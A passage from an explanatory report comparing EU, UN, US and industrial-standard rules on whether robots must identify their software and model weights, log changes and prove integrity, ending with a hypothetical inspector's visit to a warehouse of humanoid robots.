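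The number can also stay the same when the software legitimately changes. A manufacturer has to issue a new RXSWIN only if a change leads to a new or extended approval, so two cars with the same R79SWIN may run slightly different steering software. Integrity validation data also does not have to be cryptographically strong. A simple checksum catches a damaged download, but an attacker can often construct a different file with the same checksum.

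These requirements are from the regulation's original version. The UN amends its vehicle regulations in numbered series, starting with the 01 series, and the first two digits of an approval number show which version the vehicle met. An inspector should check those digits before relying on any particular clause.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software that connect to a network or another device, from baby monitors to robots. One part of it, the reporting duties, took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Makers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. The reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so a warehouse owner may not hear about a flaw until later.

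The rest applies from 11 December 2027. Products will have to protect programs, data, commands and configuration against changes, and report corruption. The weights would count as data even if the maker didn't call them software. Products must also record relevant internal activity, including changes to data and functions. The maker has to keep a software bill of materials that covers at least the main components, and show it to an authority on request. It doesn't have to give the list to customers, and the law doesn't specifically require the list to include models.

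But the act protects against changes that the *user* hasn't authorised, and it lets the user opt out of the recording. These rules are sensible for someone worried about hackers or surveillance by the maker. They don't protect an insurer who suspects the warehouse owner of loading faster, untested weights, because the owner can authorise the change and turn off the record of it.

The Commission's final guidance on the act came out on 27 July 2026, according to IBF Solutions.

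### Medical devices in the United States

American law has gone furthest on planned changes to learned models. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. In the plan, the maker describes how it intends to modify the model, how it will test each new version and what effect the changes should have. It can then release versions that follow the plan without applying again. One approval can cover several sets of weights, so a hospital can't tell from its scanner's FDA authorisation which model the scanner runs.

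FDA rules require stand-alone medical software to show its unique device identifier in plain text, either when it starts or through a menu command. If the software is downloaded, the identifier must include the version number. Like an RXSWIN, the identifier is a label that the program displays about itself. The rule doesn't cover software built into a larger device.

Since March 2023, makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet have also had to give the FDA a software bill of materials and show that the device is reasonably secure. The agency's guidance recommends checking that software is authentic before it runs and keeping records of security events. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that doesn't follow it has to persuade the agency that another method works as well.

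### Robot and industrial standards

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots and the cells they work in, was revised in 2025 and now includes cybersecurity where it affects robot safety. It doesn't provide a system for identifying learned models. Universal Robots' arms display a short checksum of their safety settings, so a technician can notice if someone has changed a speed limit. The robot's own software computes this checksum, which doesn't cover a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

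IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, is more useful for this purpose. A system that follows part 3-3 must be able to detect, record and report unauthorised changes to stored software and information, which can include model weights. It must also be able to report a list of its installed components. Part 4-2 sets requirements for individual devices, including integrity checks at start-up and, at higher security levels, signature checks and a protected root of trust. It also provides for roots of trust that belong to the equipment's owner, which could ease the conflict between makers who lock their devices and owners who want to install other software.

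Both standards are voluntary, but EN 50742 gives IEC 62443 some legal weight. According to IBF Solutions, a maker can either follow EN 50742's own method or apply the relevant parts of IEC 62443. A buyer who wants evidence should prefer a robot built to IEC 62443 and ask which security level it reached. But the standard's capabilities serve the system's operators, and a regulator would still need independent reference values to catch a dishonest maker.

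### The rules side by side

| Rule | Must the machine identify its software? | Do weights count? | Must changes go on record? | Who may see the answer? | Is cryptographic proof mandatory? | When does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, if needed for safe operation | Unclear for identification, probably yes for protection | Yes, with safety-software versions logged for five years | Anyone at the machine for the identification, national authorities for the log | No | 20 January 2027 |
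| AI Act rules for machinery | Not settled | Yes for protection against poisoning, if high-risk | Yes, through event logs | Not settled | Not settled | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No, but the maker keeps a component list | Yes for protection, as data | Yes, unless the user opts out | Authorities for the component list | No | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
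| UN Regulation 156 | Yes, by RXSWIN or version number | Only as part of software relevant to an approval | Yes, in the manufacturer's register | Anyone with a reader for the number, authorities for the register | No | January 2021 |
| US medical-device rules | Yes, for stand-alone software | No separate rule for identifying them | The maker documents planned model changes | Users for the identifier, the FDA for the component list | No, though guidance recommends integrity checks | Component list since March 2023 |
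| IEC 62443 | Yes, through a component list | Yes, as stored information | Yes | Authorised users of the system | Signature checks at higher levels | Voluntary |

### An inspector at the warehouse in February 2027

Suppose a national inspector visits the warehouse in February 2027, after the ten new humanoids have arrived. For each of the ten, the inspector can ask to see the software that the robot needs to operate safely, and evidence of any intervention since delivery. With a reasoned request, the inspector can also obtain the log of safety-software versions and the maker's technical documentation, which includes the risk assessment. The authority can also ask for the safety software's source code or programming logic if that is necessary to check compliance.

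No duty to identify software applies to the other 30 robots, but the inspector's powers under the EU's market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, cover all 40. Authorities can require access to a product's embedded software when they need it to assess compliance. They can also buy a sample, under a false identity if necessary, and reverse-engineer it. An authority could use these powers to extract the VLA from one robot, hash it and compare the result with the testing laboratory's value.

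That would be a real measurement, made without the maker's help, but it would cover only one robot on one day. It would take specialists, possibly weeks of work, and a laboratory hash of the same compiled file. No law in the table requires the maker to obtain that hash.

For the rest of the fleet, the inspector would have to rely on version labels and logs. If a new robot's screen shows "VLA 7.2", the inspector has to take the maker's word that the file in memory is version 7.2, and that version 7.2 is what the laboratory tested. If the screen doesn't list the VLA, the maker may reply that it isn't safety software, and the inspector would have to dispute this without an official guide to AI safety functions. An empty log might mean that nobody has changed the robot, or that someone has deleted the entries.

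The inspector would learn least about the planner, because it isn't installed on any of the robots, its operator can replace it overnight, and the Machinery Regulation requires only that the connection to it not lead to a hazardous situation.
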